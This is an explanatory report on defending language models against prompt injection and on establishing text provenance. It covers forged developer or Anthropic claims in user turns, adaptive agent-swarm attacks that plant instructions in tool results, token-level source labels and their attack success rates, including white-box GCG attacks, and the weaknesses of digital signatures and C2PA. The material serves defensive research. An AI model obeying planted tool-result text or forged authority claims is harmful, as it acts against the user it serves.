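A user can type "This is the developer" or "Message from Anthropic" as easily as someone can put "Source: Reuters" on a website. Under OpenAI's rules, an instruction has the authority of the message that contains it. A user message that claims to come from the developer is still a user message, so the model doesn't have to decide whether the claim is true. Only OpenAI can supply instructions at the system level.

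Anthropic's rule leaves more to judgement, partly because such a claim can be genuine. Operators normally write in the system prompt, but they can also insert text into the conversation. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should be wary of giving more than a user's level of trust to content in the user's turn that is attributed, without verification, to the operator or Anthropic. Claude should also assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic, and be suspicious of unverified claims to the contrary.

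Requests to be more careful are an exception. If the system prompt allows swearing and a message in the user's turn that claims to come from the operator forbids it, Claude can stop swearing, because it would do the same for a user. The sender's identity matters only when the request needs more authority than a user has. A forged request for caution can still make an assistant less useful, but it can't unlock restricted behavior.

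Both sets of rules describe how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully follow the spec, and Askell and colleagues state that Claude may not always reflect the constitution.

### How well current models resist

The best models now do very well against attacks that people have already written. Attacks from the GraySwan Arena, a public competition, succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which cites Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The 720 failed attempts on Claude that Willison reported in July are consistent with these results.

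Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested models against attackers that adapt. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools for a user and the last tool result contains planted text. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the assistant to record blood pressure readings in a health app. The attacker's goals were deliberately harmless. A model that knows about security might refuse to send passwords to a stranger even if it had mistaken the stranger's text for the user's. Refusing to record a blood pressure reading depends more on noticing that the user never asked for it.

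The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and their best results. Each could test 20 versions of the planted text on the target model, for a total of 320 queries per scenario. An attack succeeded only if the assistant called the intended tool with almost exactly the intended values. With Gemini 4 Argon running the attacks, the models resisted in this share of scenarios:

| Target model | Within 150 queries | Within all 320 queries |
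|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The model resisted every attempt in 66 of the 100 scenarios and failed at least once in the other 34, with up to 320 attempts at each. A single attempt was far less likely to succeed. If every attempt had the same small chance p of success, the share of scenarios with no successful attempt after n tries would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That share was 87% after 150 attempts, which implies a p of about 0.0009, or roughly 1 in 1,100. At that rate, the share after 320 attempts would be 0.87^(320/150), or 74%. The actual figure of 66% is lower, which suggests that the agents learned as they went, although with 100 scenarios the difference could be chance.

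Gemini 4 Argon's resistance depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. When three earlier Gemini models ran the attacks, it resisted within 150 queries in 99% to 100% of scenarios. A model that looks safe today may therefore become easier to attack when attackers get stronger models, even though it hasn't changed.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the additional defences that surround Gemini in products, so these figures describe models without them. They did not test Claude or GPT models as targets. Someone who plants text in a web page also can't usually watch a stranger's assistant react to it hundreds of times, but may be able to practise on the same model through their own account.

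The experiments on forged labels left open whether a model resists because it tracks where text entered or because it recognises a familiar trick, and these results also help answer that question. Gemini 4 Argon's 87% with harmless goals shows that its resistance doesn't depend entirely on spotting a dangerous request. But the attacking agents did better when they made the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task, or reworded the text to sound less suspicious, and neither change would have helped if the model had relied only on the tool role.

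### What roles leave out about origin

Like marks, roles don't show who wrote the text a tool returns. If the search tool returns two pages about the interest rate, a genuine report from Reuters' own website and a forgery on the unrelated domain, both arrive in tool messages. A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would follow no instructions in either page, but the role wouldn't help it decide which page to believe.

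Instruction hierarchy training doesn't address false statements. In the SearchGEO tests, search agents almost never obeyed hidden commands in web pages, but many still believed fabricated claims.

Both companies want their models to judge reliability as well as authority. Askell and colleagues, for example, want Claude to trust a well-established programming tool more than a low-quality website. To do that, the model needs to know which tool or website a text came from, but the role doesn't contain that.

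Some interfaces have a separate field for a text's source. The message format in OpenAI's October 2025 spec does not, so a page's address has to go in the content. Apart from the role and the content, that format's fields cover only who receives a message, the model's settings, and whether the assistant has finished its turn. Anthropic's interface does have source fields, as described earlier. Anthropic's software fills in the address for its own search and fetch tools, and developers fill in the source for results they supply themselves.

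A developer can distinguish the two interest-rate pages by filling the source field with the address the program contacted, since only one page came from Reuters' website. The pages' rank in the instruction hierarchy doesn't change. The address and the forged "Source: Reuters" line are both part of a tool result, and the role marker doesn't show that software recorded the address and a stranger typed the line.

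## Source labels built into the network

An application can record where every word in the prompt came from, but it normally passes that information to the model as more tokens, such as role markers. Some researchers instead give the network a second sequence beside the tokens, with one source label for each token. In the interest-rate example, the two sequences would look like this:

| Tokens | Has | the | bank | … | Source | : | Reuters |
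|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | user | user | user | … | web | web | web |

The page's author can write anything in the top row but can't change the bottom row, which the application fills in from its own records. If the page contains the words "label: user", those tokens still get the label "web". The labels are therefore an out-of-band channel that extends into the network. A page's author can't produce genuine role markers or random markers either, but those arrive in the same stream as the page, so the model has to infer which tokens they apply to.

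*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to label every token. Role markers are only a few tokens long, so their influence may fade over a long document.

### Embeddings and attention

A network first looks up each token in a table that gives a list of numbers for it, called an embedding. Normally, "Reuters" has the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. The network's layers then revise these lists by attention, which lets each token take in information from earlier ones. For token i, a layer computes a query qᵢ, and for each token j that it can draw on, a key kⱼ. How well they match gives a score:

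sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here, d is the length of the query and key. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Token i takes in more from token j when the weight is higher. Each layer has many units, called heads, that do this in parallel. A source label can change the embeddings, the attention scores or both.

### Adding a vector for each role

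Instructional segment embedding, Wu and colleagues' design, adds a vector to each token's embedding according to its role. For a token t with role h, the network receives:

x = E_tok[t] + E_seg[h]

E_tok is the ordinary embedding table. E_seg is a small table with one row each for system text, user text, data and the model's own output. If an embedding has 4,096 numbers, the four rows add only 16,384 numbers to a model that has billions. The model learns what the rows mean through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

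Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, then planted commands in the data telling the model to print "hacked". Attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average when special delimiter tokens separated the data, and 34% with segment embeddings. When the training also included attacks, familiar attacks almost never succeeded with either method, but attacks that placed the command at both ends of the data succeeded 17% of the time with delimiters and 10% with segment embeddings. Scores for ordinary instruction-following stayed within two points. All these attacks were static, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limited robustness against adaptive ones.

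### Rotating the embeddings of data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens and leave those of instructions alone. They divide each embedding into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

Suppose the embedding of "send" is (3, 1). It stays (3, 1) in the user's request, but in a web page the network rotates it 90 degrees to (−1, 3). The rotated vector has the same length as the original, and the two are at right angles because their dot product, 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3, is 0.

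The rotation also preserves the relationships between data tokens. If "send" is (3, 1) and "post" is (2, 2), their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Rotation turns them into (−1, 3) and (−2, 2), whose dot product is also 8. The network can therefore reuse what it has learned about related words.

The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model still needs fine-tuning to learn to treat rotated text as data. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 51,800 ordinary examples without any attacks. They then put an unrelated request in either the instructions or the data. The separation score is the share of requests that a model ignores in the data, out of those it carries out in the instructions. These are the scores for four of the models:

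| Model | Delimiters only | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

Segment embeddings gave no consistent advantage over delimiters in these experiments, so the gains that Wu and colleagues found may depend on the model and the training. ASIDE lowered average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on the "hacked" test. The benefit varied between models, and attack success on Llama 2 7B rose from 45% to 50% when the command appeared at both ends of the data. Usefulness changed little, except that the share of legitimate requests Mistral 7B carried out in the separation test fell from 45% to 25%.

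The difference between the two designs may come from how long the label lasts inside the network. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B could tell instructions from data perfectly at the input with either design. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the level of the model without labels with segment embeddings, but stayed higher with ASIDE. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to add a trainable vector for each token's privilege at every layer.

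Zverev and colleagues also showed that the label itself affects behaviour. They took prompts with a request planted in the data and gave only that request the embeddings used for instructions. The model then carried out the request almost twice as often, although the words were the same. The role-probe experiments on attack success lacked this control.

The *ASIDE* experiments used existing benchmarks and included no white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's weights to optimise the planted text. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on ASIDE, applied it to gpt-oss-20b and found that it made the model much less useful. The model answered single questions about as well as before, but when the prompt included five worked examples, its score on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro fell from 68% to 52%. It also largely lost the ability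 to call tools. Shilov and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning the whole model on narrow, single-turn data caused these problems.

### Biasing attention against untrusted text

Provenance-Aware Transformers, which Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, introduced in September 2026, use labels in both the embeddings and the attention scores. They sort tokens into four classes, called rings:

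- Ring 0 is the operator's instructions.
- Ring 1 is the model's own earlier output.
- Ring 2 is the user's input and anything else the application permits.
- Ring 3 is untrusted text from outside.

The embedding of a token t in ring r becomes:

x = E_tok[t] + α E_org[r]

This is a segment embedding scaled by a learned strength, α, which starts at 0.1. The network rescales its inputs immediately afterwards, so the origin vector would have less effect if the word embeddings grew during training. Training can increase α to compensate.

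The attention score also gets an extra term:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b(rᵢ, rⱼ)

All layers and heads share one table of 16 values for b. The researchers initially set b to a large negative number where a token in ring 1 or 2 attends to one in ring 3, and to zero elsewhere. Training then adjusted the table. They included ring 2 because user text that comes after a web page could otherwise absorb the page's content and pass it on to the answer.

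To see what the bias does, suppose a token in the model's answer can attend to one trusted token with a score of 1 and one untrusted token with a score of 2:

| | Trusted token | Untrusted token |
|---|---|---|
| Score without bias | 1 | 2 |
| Weight without bias | e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 27% | e² / (e¹ + e²) = 73% |
| Score with a bias of −4 | 1 | −2 |
| Weight with a bias of −4 | e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻²) = 95% | e⁻² / (e¹ + e⁻²) = 5% |

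Zhang and colleagues call this a "physical-level separation", but a finite bias can't bring the untrusted token's weight to zero. If an attacker finds wording that raises the token's score from 2 to 6, its weight returns to 73%. An attacker can also add more text, since 100 untrusted tokens with a score of 2 would together get 83% of the weight despite the bias. A bias of minus infinity would remove the page's influence, but then the model couldn't use the page at all.

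### How well the attention bias worked

Zhang and colleagues trained four models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters in two stages. The first used 105,000 examples of conversation, exam questions, mathematics and code, to restore ordinary ability after the change to the network. The second used 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contained a planted instruction that the model had to ignore. The researchers also trained versions on the same data without any source labels. For Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded at these rates:

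| Test | Original model | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, similar to the training data | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack, new tasks | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel, new tasks | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor, new tasks | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GCG, white-box | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| NeuExe, white-box | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

Training without labels produced most of the improvement, but labels helped with unfamiliar tasks. Labels made a larger difference for Mistral 7B, where attacks on PI-Attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without them and 0.03% with them. The attention bias was essential to the trained models. When the researchers set it to zero in the finished Llama model, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, more often than on the original model.

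GCG uses the network's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to obey. Zhang and colleagues ran each white-box attack for 2,000 steps and looked for text that would work across many prompts. They argue that an attacker gains nothing by optimising the text, because no text changes its ring. But the attacker only needs to change how the model responds to ring 3 text, and these two attacks don't show how hard that would be if the attacker tailored the text to one prompt.

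A judge comparing ordinary answers preferred the Llama model with labels to the original 49% of the time, where 50% means equal quality. The figure was 61% for Qwen2.5 7B and 43% for Mistral 7B. Without the first training stage, Llama's figure fell to 29%, but its resistance to attack hardly changed.

A more serious limitation of the attack results comes from how the researchers labelled the text. In the second training stage, they put only the planted instruction in ring 3 and the rest of the document in ring 2. The held-out SEP test came from the same data. In a real application, nobody knows in advance which sentence in a web page is an attack, so the whole page would have to go in ring 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model suppresses legitimate text there as much as injected instructions. The comparison of ordinary answers used open-ended requests, so it didn't measure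 how well the model can answer from an untrusted page. The near-zero attack rates show that the model can ignore a passage the application has singled out, which is much easier than using a page safely.

### Using a page without obeying it

Shilov and colleagues measured what happens when a model has to use the text it is suppressing. Their agents needed information from tool results, all of which the application labelled as untrusted. In one experiment on gpt-oss-20b, they reduced attention to those results by the same factor in every head, without retraining the model. In AgentDojo tasks with attacks, the results were:

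| Attention to untrusted text, relative to trusted text | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| Multiplied by 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| Multiplied by 0.04 | 22.6% | Below 0.4% |
| Learned separately for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

The last row is Shilov and colleagues' own design, Heads of Security, which learns how much each head should attend to untrusted text. Most heads reduced their attention to it, but a minority increased it. This suggests that a single bias does not suit all heads, although a model trained with such a bias, like Zhang and colleagues', might adapt to it better.

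When Shilov and colleagues repeated Ye and colleagues' role probes on this design, they found that the network represented tool results more reliably as tool results and planted commands less as the user's. But a model can stop obeying attacks and also become less likely to warn the user about them. When asked to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, this model reported 3% of them, compared with 11% for the original model.

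### A genuine label with a learned effect

In all these designs, the application guarantees the label, but only training determines what the model does with it. In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) left Qwen3.5-9B's weights unchanged and trained small add-on networks that edit the hidden states of labelled text at nearly every layer. The label means "do not execute instructions in this span". This method raised the separation score from 24% to 99% and reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 12.8% to zero. An attacker who used GCG with access to the weights still succeeded on 72% of 50 test items by finding text that made the model disregard the label, without removing or forging it. Further training against such attacks reduced the figure to 14%.

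Heads of Security also made attacks harder without ruling them out. At medium reasoning effort, another model trained to write attacks using only the target's responses succeeded up to 97% of the time against the original gpt-oss-20b and up to 10% against the defended one. At low effort, the highest rate against the defended model was 36%. White-box attackers still reached a 50% success rate, but needed about three times as much computation as they did against the original model.

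Token labels could handle pasted text better than message roles do because they can change within a message. However, the interface would have to record which part the user pasted. One shared "data" label doesn't separate emails from different senders, and neither does a single pair of delimiters.

Like marks and roles, these labels don't indicate whether a page is true. Suppressing ring 3 strongly enough to keep out a false report also keeps out a true one. With Penman's overlay, by contrast, the model could still quote all 500 labelled test passages exactly and answered questions about labelled text as well as before. It could therefore repeat the forged interest-rate rise just as accurately.

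### A label for each publisher

To help a model decide what to believe, a label would have to identify the publisher, or at least a class of publishers with a similar record. A table of vectors for 10,000 publishers, with 4,096 numbers each, would add only about 41 million entries, around half a percent of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. A table of attention biases for every pair of publishers would need 100 million entries, so designers would probably set those biases for groups of publishers instead.

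Training would be harder. The model would need examples that pair the same two conflicting reports with different publisher labels, where the right answer depends on the labels. Otherwise it could learn to judge the wording and ignore the label. The model would also need enough examples for each publisher, and the developer would have to update it when a new publisher appeared or an old one became less reliable. The application would need its own evidence of who published the text.

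None of these papers reports training a label for individual publishers. Wu and colleagues suggest separate labels for web pages and tool results, Zverev and colleagues suggest further rotations, and Zhang and colleagues suggest more rings, but none of them tested these extensions.

In the closest experiment, Penman trained twelve labels with arbitrary meanings, such as "underlined in blue". The application put these labels on up to ten passages in a prompt. When one of the passages matched the question, the model returned exactly that passage 99.5% of the time, so networks can distinguish at least twelve labels. Penman computed each label's vector from a phrase describing it. A developer might therefore create a label for a new publisher from its name, and the model might connect the label with what it has already learned about that publisher. However, although the model could locate passages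 with labels it had not seen in training, it did not learn new behaviours from those labels.

No frontier developer appears to have reported using a separate sequence of source labels. Penman writes that the software that runs models normally delivers information about origin as tokens, and the message formats that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are consistent with this. Either company could use source labels internally without saying so. Developers who access a model only through a vendor's interface can't add the labels, because they change the network's calculations. The largest model in these experiments had 70 billion parameters. Attention biases can't be used in layers that replace ordinary attention with a method that needs less computation, as three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5-9B do.

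## What a digital signature proves about a text's origin

An application needs evidence that Reuters published a text before labeling it "Reuters". The web address is good evidence for a page on Reuters' own website, but not for a copy hosted elsewhere. A digital signature can be included with the copy. The signer computes this value from the text with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

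### How signing works

Suppose Reuters signs its report about the interest rate:

1. Reuters generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
2. Its software computes the report's hash, a short number that a public procedure derives from the text. SHA-256, a common procedure, produces 256 binary digits for a text of any length. Changing one letter gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.
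3. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which it attaches to the report.
4. A reader's software hashes the text it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits that hash.

RSA, an older signature method that is still common, shows how readers can check a signature that they couldn't have made. The public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. "Mod n" means the remainder after division by n:

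signature = hash^d mod n

check: signature^e mod n = hash

Suppose n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, and the report's hash is 4. The signature is 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The reader computes 16^3 mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash. If a forger changes "raised" to "cut" and the new hash is 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. The forger needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, and can soon find 14 by trying every number. In practice n often has 617 digits, and no published method lets a forger find a valid signature for such a key in a practical amount of time.

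A forger can type "Source: Reuters" above any text, but can't produce a signature for that text that verifies under Reuters' key. Copying the signature from a genuine report doesn't help, because that signature verifies only for that report.

### Connecting a key to a name

Verifying a digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the text, but not who the holder is. A forger can generate a new key pair and publish the public key under the name "Reuters", and that name is just another in-band claim.

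A certificate is a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name, and an organisation called a certificate authority signs it. The reader's software may need a second certificate to check the authority's key, and perhaps a third to check the second. The chain has to end at a key on a list that the software already trusts. A page's author can't add a key to that list, so the list is an out-of-band channel.

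Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, signed test images with a certificate they had issued to themselves. A public checking tool accepted the signatures as intact but warned that it did not recognise the issuer. A forger who issued their own certificate under the name "Reuters" would trigger the same warning, and software that ignored the warning would accept the forgery.

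IPTC (2024), a technical standards body for the news media, announced a separate list of certificates for news publishers, whose identities it verifies. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR were the first on the list, and IPTC has since added Agence France-Presse, Deutsche Welle and others. If Reuters had such a certificate, an application could take the publisher's name from the list instead of from the page. A valid signature would then have a very high likelihood ratio, limited mainly by stolen keys and mistakes in issuing certificates.

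### Web connections, emails and files

Three widely used systems apply signatures to different things:

| System | Who signs | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS, for web connections | The web server | The server controls this domain | Who wrote the page |
| DKIM, for email | A mail server acting for a domain | The domain signed this message | Which person wrote it |
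| C2PA, for files | A publisher, a device or a program | The signer vouched for this file and the statements attached to it | Whether the statements are true |

TLS protects connections to web addresses that begin with "https". The server sends a certificate for its domain and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the private key. The two sides then agree on temporary keys, which protect the page on its way to the application. An attacker on the network between them can't alter the page or pose as the server.

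In the interest-rate example, the TLS check succeeds because the unrelated domain has a genuine certificate for its own name. The check confirms the address field but not the "Source: Reuters" line. A recording of the session also wouldn't prove to anyone else where the page came from. Both sides hold the temporary keys, so the application could have invented the page itself.

With DKIM, the sending mail server hashes the body of an email and signs that hash together with some of the headers, such as the sender and subject. The receiver checks the signature using a public key from the domain's public records, which only the domain's owner can edit. The signing domain can differ from the one in the sender's address, so the receiver has to compare them. Even when they match, the check passes for anything the domain sends. The phishing email that a chief executive forwarded to a secretary would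 pass under the company's own domain, because the company's server sent it. DKIM also lets a sender sign only the first part of the body, in which case anyone can add text at the end without invalidating the signature.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its specification, *Content Credentials*, defines a manifest, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The manifest contains statements called assertions, such as which camera took a photograph or which edits someone made. It also contains a hash of the file, so a check will reveal if someone has moved the manifest to a different file. An editing program can add a new manifest that refers to the earlier ones.

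The signer of a manifest may not be the author or publisher. C2PA's own trust list covers authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software. By 2026, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, only products that had passed C2PA's conformance programme could make signatures that validate as trusted. A signature from a camera or an editing program doesn't identify the news organisation that used it, so publishers wanted a separate list.

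### How far C2PA covers text

Most work on C2PA has concerned images, audio and video. In January 2026, Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, one of C2PA's founders, wrote in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that signed manifests worked only for text in formats that can hold metadata, such as PDF and Office documents.

Version 2.3 of the specification, from December 2025, had just added a method for plain text. The method turns each byte of the manifest into one of 256 invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of the character before them. For example, the byte for the letter C is 67, and it becomes U+E0133. The software puts the sequence after the visible text so that someone who copies all of the text also copies the manifest.

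Each invisible character takes three or four bytes, so a 10,000-byte manifest adds about 39,000 bytes of invisible text. If an application passed this text to a language model, the text could use far more tokens than the article. An application that deletes invisible characters to guard against hidden commands would also delete the manifest.

Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the three methods for text in version 2.4 of the C2PA specification, from April 2026. Encypher sells signing services and wrote C2PA's text specification. Text can carry its manifest in invisible characters, a web page can carry it in a script element or link to it from the page's header, and source code can carry a reference to it in a comment. The header link suits news sites best because it adds almost nothing to the page.

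In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the scheme's use of invisible characters breaks the Unicode standard's rules for variation selectors, though they accept that it is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. They suggest that the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, may have created the urgency. They add that Microsoft will argue that plain text should be outside that requirement.

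C2PA can now cover a news article, but publishers seem to have used it mainly for other media. The sample content from signing publishers in IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* consists of video and still images. An assistant that reads the news in 2026 will probably find few signed articles.

### Cutting, converting and summarising a signed page

RAG systems usually cut documents into chunks of a few hundred words and retrieve only the chunks that seem relevant. A C2PA signature on plain text can't be verified from a single chunk, because the hash covers the whole text. If an application cuts a signed article into five chunks, the first four have no manifest. The fifth has the manifest at its end, but its text doesn't match the hash, so a checking program would report tampering even though nobody had changed the wording.

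Converting text causes similar problems. Unicode can represent characters such as "é" in two ways, so C2PA's rules require software to convert both to the same form before hashing. The rules don't account for software that straightens quotation marks or removes blank lines. When an application extracts the readable text from a web page, it normally discards the header and scripts, along with the manifest or the link to it.

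Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, define a measure of how well a signal survives such processing:

durability = P(check succeeds after processing | check succeeded before)

If signatures verify on 1,000 pages when the application fetches them, and on 20 of those pages after it extracts the text, the durability is 0.02. Durability depends as much on how the text reaches the model as on the signature, and it is zero for plain text that the application always splits into pieces.

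C2PA has a method for checking parts of a large video, which publishers could in principle use for paragraphs. The software hashes each segment, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which the signer signs. With eight segments, a viewer can check any one of them using three additional hashes. An application could verify a single paragraph of a Reuters report in the same way. The paragraph could still mislead on its own, since "The bank has raised its rate, a post claimed" may come just before a paragraph that denies it.

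A summary is a new text that the publisher never signed. The company that runs the summarising software can sign it and list the original as an ingredient, but the company, not the publisher, is then responsible for the summary. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) similarly have each record list the records it came from, and a program follows those links back to the original sources. Five signed summaries of one report therefore count as one source, as long as no links are missing.

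An application that wants to use a signature has to check it on the complete, unaltered page, before doing anything else to it.

### How C2PA manifests fail

The easiest attack is to delete the manifest, which C2PA states it does not protect against. The attacker can then change the text and sign it again with another certificate. The new signature is valid but under a different name, so software that checks only for validity would accept it. An application has to compare the signer with the expected publisher.

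Other failures come from C2PA's own rules. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, published a security analysis of C2PA in April. They found that the specification makes two security claims and lacks three other guarantees that any such system needs, and that C2PA achieves none of the five:

| Security goal | Claimed by C2PA? | An example of how it fails |
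|---|---|---|
| Detect changes to the manifest | Yes | Checking programs may accept a key whose certificate the issuer has revoked |
| Detect changes to the file outside excluded parts | Yes | The same |
| Detect changes anywhere in the file | No | An attacker can alter the excluded parts |
| Agree on when the signer signed | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
| Give the same verdict in every checking program | No | Two programs disagree about one image |

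An issuer revokes a certificate when the certificate's private key is no longer safe. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional because of privacy concerns. It allows only one method, in which the program queries a server about an individual certificate and so reveals which one it is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a list of all revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would be better for both privacy and security.

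In one reported case, Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither result showed that the certificate had been revoked.

The excluded parts exist so people can remove private details, such as a location, without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put a photograph's GPS coordinates in such a part. The researchers changed the coordinates, and a checking program displayed the false location without a warning. C2PA's rules for plain text are stricter. The excluded part has to match the invisible manifest exactly, so this trick shouldn't work on a sentence in an article.

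Timestamps matter more for news text. A timestamp covers the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. A genuine report of last month's rate rise could then appear to date from today, unless the text gives the date.

Signatures can also stop working without an attack, although the specification says that a photograph's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA trial passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, even though the file had not changed. Expired certificates are part of the cause.

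Golaszewski and colleagues criticize how C2PA uses cryptographic methods that they consider well tested. Version 2.3 of C2PA and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Although they call C2PA promising, they advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

### A valid manifest that contradicts the image

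Nemecek and colleagues showed in March 2026 that a signer can make a false statement without breaking any cryptographic rule. They generated 500 images with the AI model Stable Diffusion XL and marked each as AI-generated with an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that software can detect. They then signed the images with a manifest that described them as the result of editing in a photo program and left out the field for AI origin, which is optional in C2PA.

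All 500 images had a valid manifest that gave no sign of AI, and all 500 still had the watermark. When the researchers submitted one to the public checking tool, it displayed the image as a human edit. The tool's only warning was about the home-made certificate, and using a trusted certificate would have removed that warning.

A program that compared the manifest with the watermark classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including some that had been compressed or cropped. The test conditions were favorable, because the researchers added the watermarks themselves and nobody tried to remove them. If an attacker removed the watermark, the program would have nothing to check a false manifest against.

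### The defenders' reply

C2PA's supporters don't claim that a manifest proves its contents are true. One of the coalition's principles is that the specification should cover only whether provenance data is well formed, intact and connected to the file, not whether it is good or bad. Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. On this view, the false manifests in the March experiment are lies by an identifiable signer, and the remedy is to stop trusting that signer.

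Young and colleagues anticipated many of these problems before either critique was published. They propose adding a watermark with an identifier that lets software find the original manifest after someone has deleted it. They also recommend that certificates show how secure the signing device is, which version 2.3 made possible, and that public tools display by default only results they can establish with high confidence. They still expect that the most capable attackers, such as governments, could defeat all of these methods.

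The reply is convincing about false statements, since no signature scheme could prevent a signer from lying. It is weaker on revocation, because holding signers responsible works only if checking programs stop accepting their signatures after revocation, and Golaszewski and colleagues found programs that didn't. Young and colleagues say that the lists of trusted signers need regular updates after security incidents, but their main remedy for deleted manifests doesn't work as well for text. They acknowledge that paraphrasing can remove a text watermark and that watermarks are hard to detect in short passages.

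### Who vouched for a text and whether it is true

Alpay and Alpay give a short proof that a signature can't establish that a text is true. For example, Reuters could use the same keys to sign the same report that a bank raised its rate in two possible worlds, one where the bank did and one where Reuters made an honest mistake. The checking program receives identical data in both worlds, so it can't give the right answer in both.

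A text's digital signature doesn't authenticate the people quoted in it. If a signed Reuters report quotes a bank's governor, the governor hasn't signed anything, so the signature is evidence only that Reuters attributed those words to the governor.

IPTC makes the same distinction in its policy for news publishers. It verifies that publishers are who they say they are, but doesn't claim that their content is true. It can revoke a certificate if someone steals the key, but won't revoke one for editorial reasons. A publisher that regularly printed false stories could therefore keep a valid certificate.

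### What a missing signature shows

Suppose an application finds 1,000 passages with the line "Source: Reuters", 500 of them genuine, and that 5% of the genuine passages and none of the forgeries have a valid signature. The application can accept the 25 signed passages as Reuters' work. Of the other 975, 475 (49%) are genuine, so a missing signature lowers the probability that a passage is genuine by about one percentage point, from 50%.

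| Genuine passages that arrive signed | Genuine among the unsigned | Probability that an unsigned passage is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 of 975 | 49% |
| 50% | 250 of 750 | 33% |
| 95% | 25 of 525 | 5% |
| 99% | 5 of 505 | 1% |

The 5% signing rate is an assumption. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labels, but the rate for news articles is probably much lower, given how recently C2PA added text. If 5% of genuine reports were signed, a rule that rejected every unsigned passage would stop all 500 forgeries, but also 95% of the genuine reports. Young and colleagues warn of this danger for photographs and recordings, and want the industry to keep people from dismissing authentic media just because it has no manifest.

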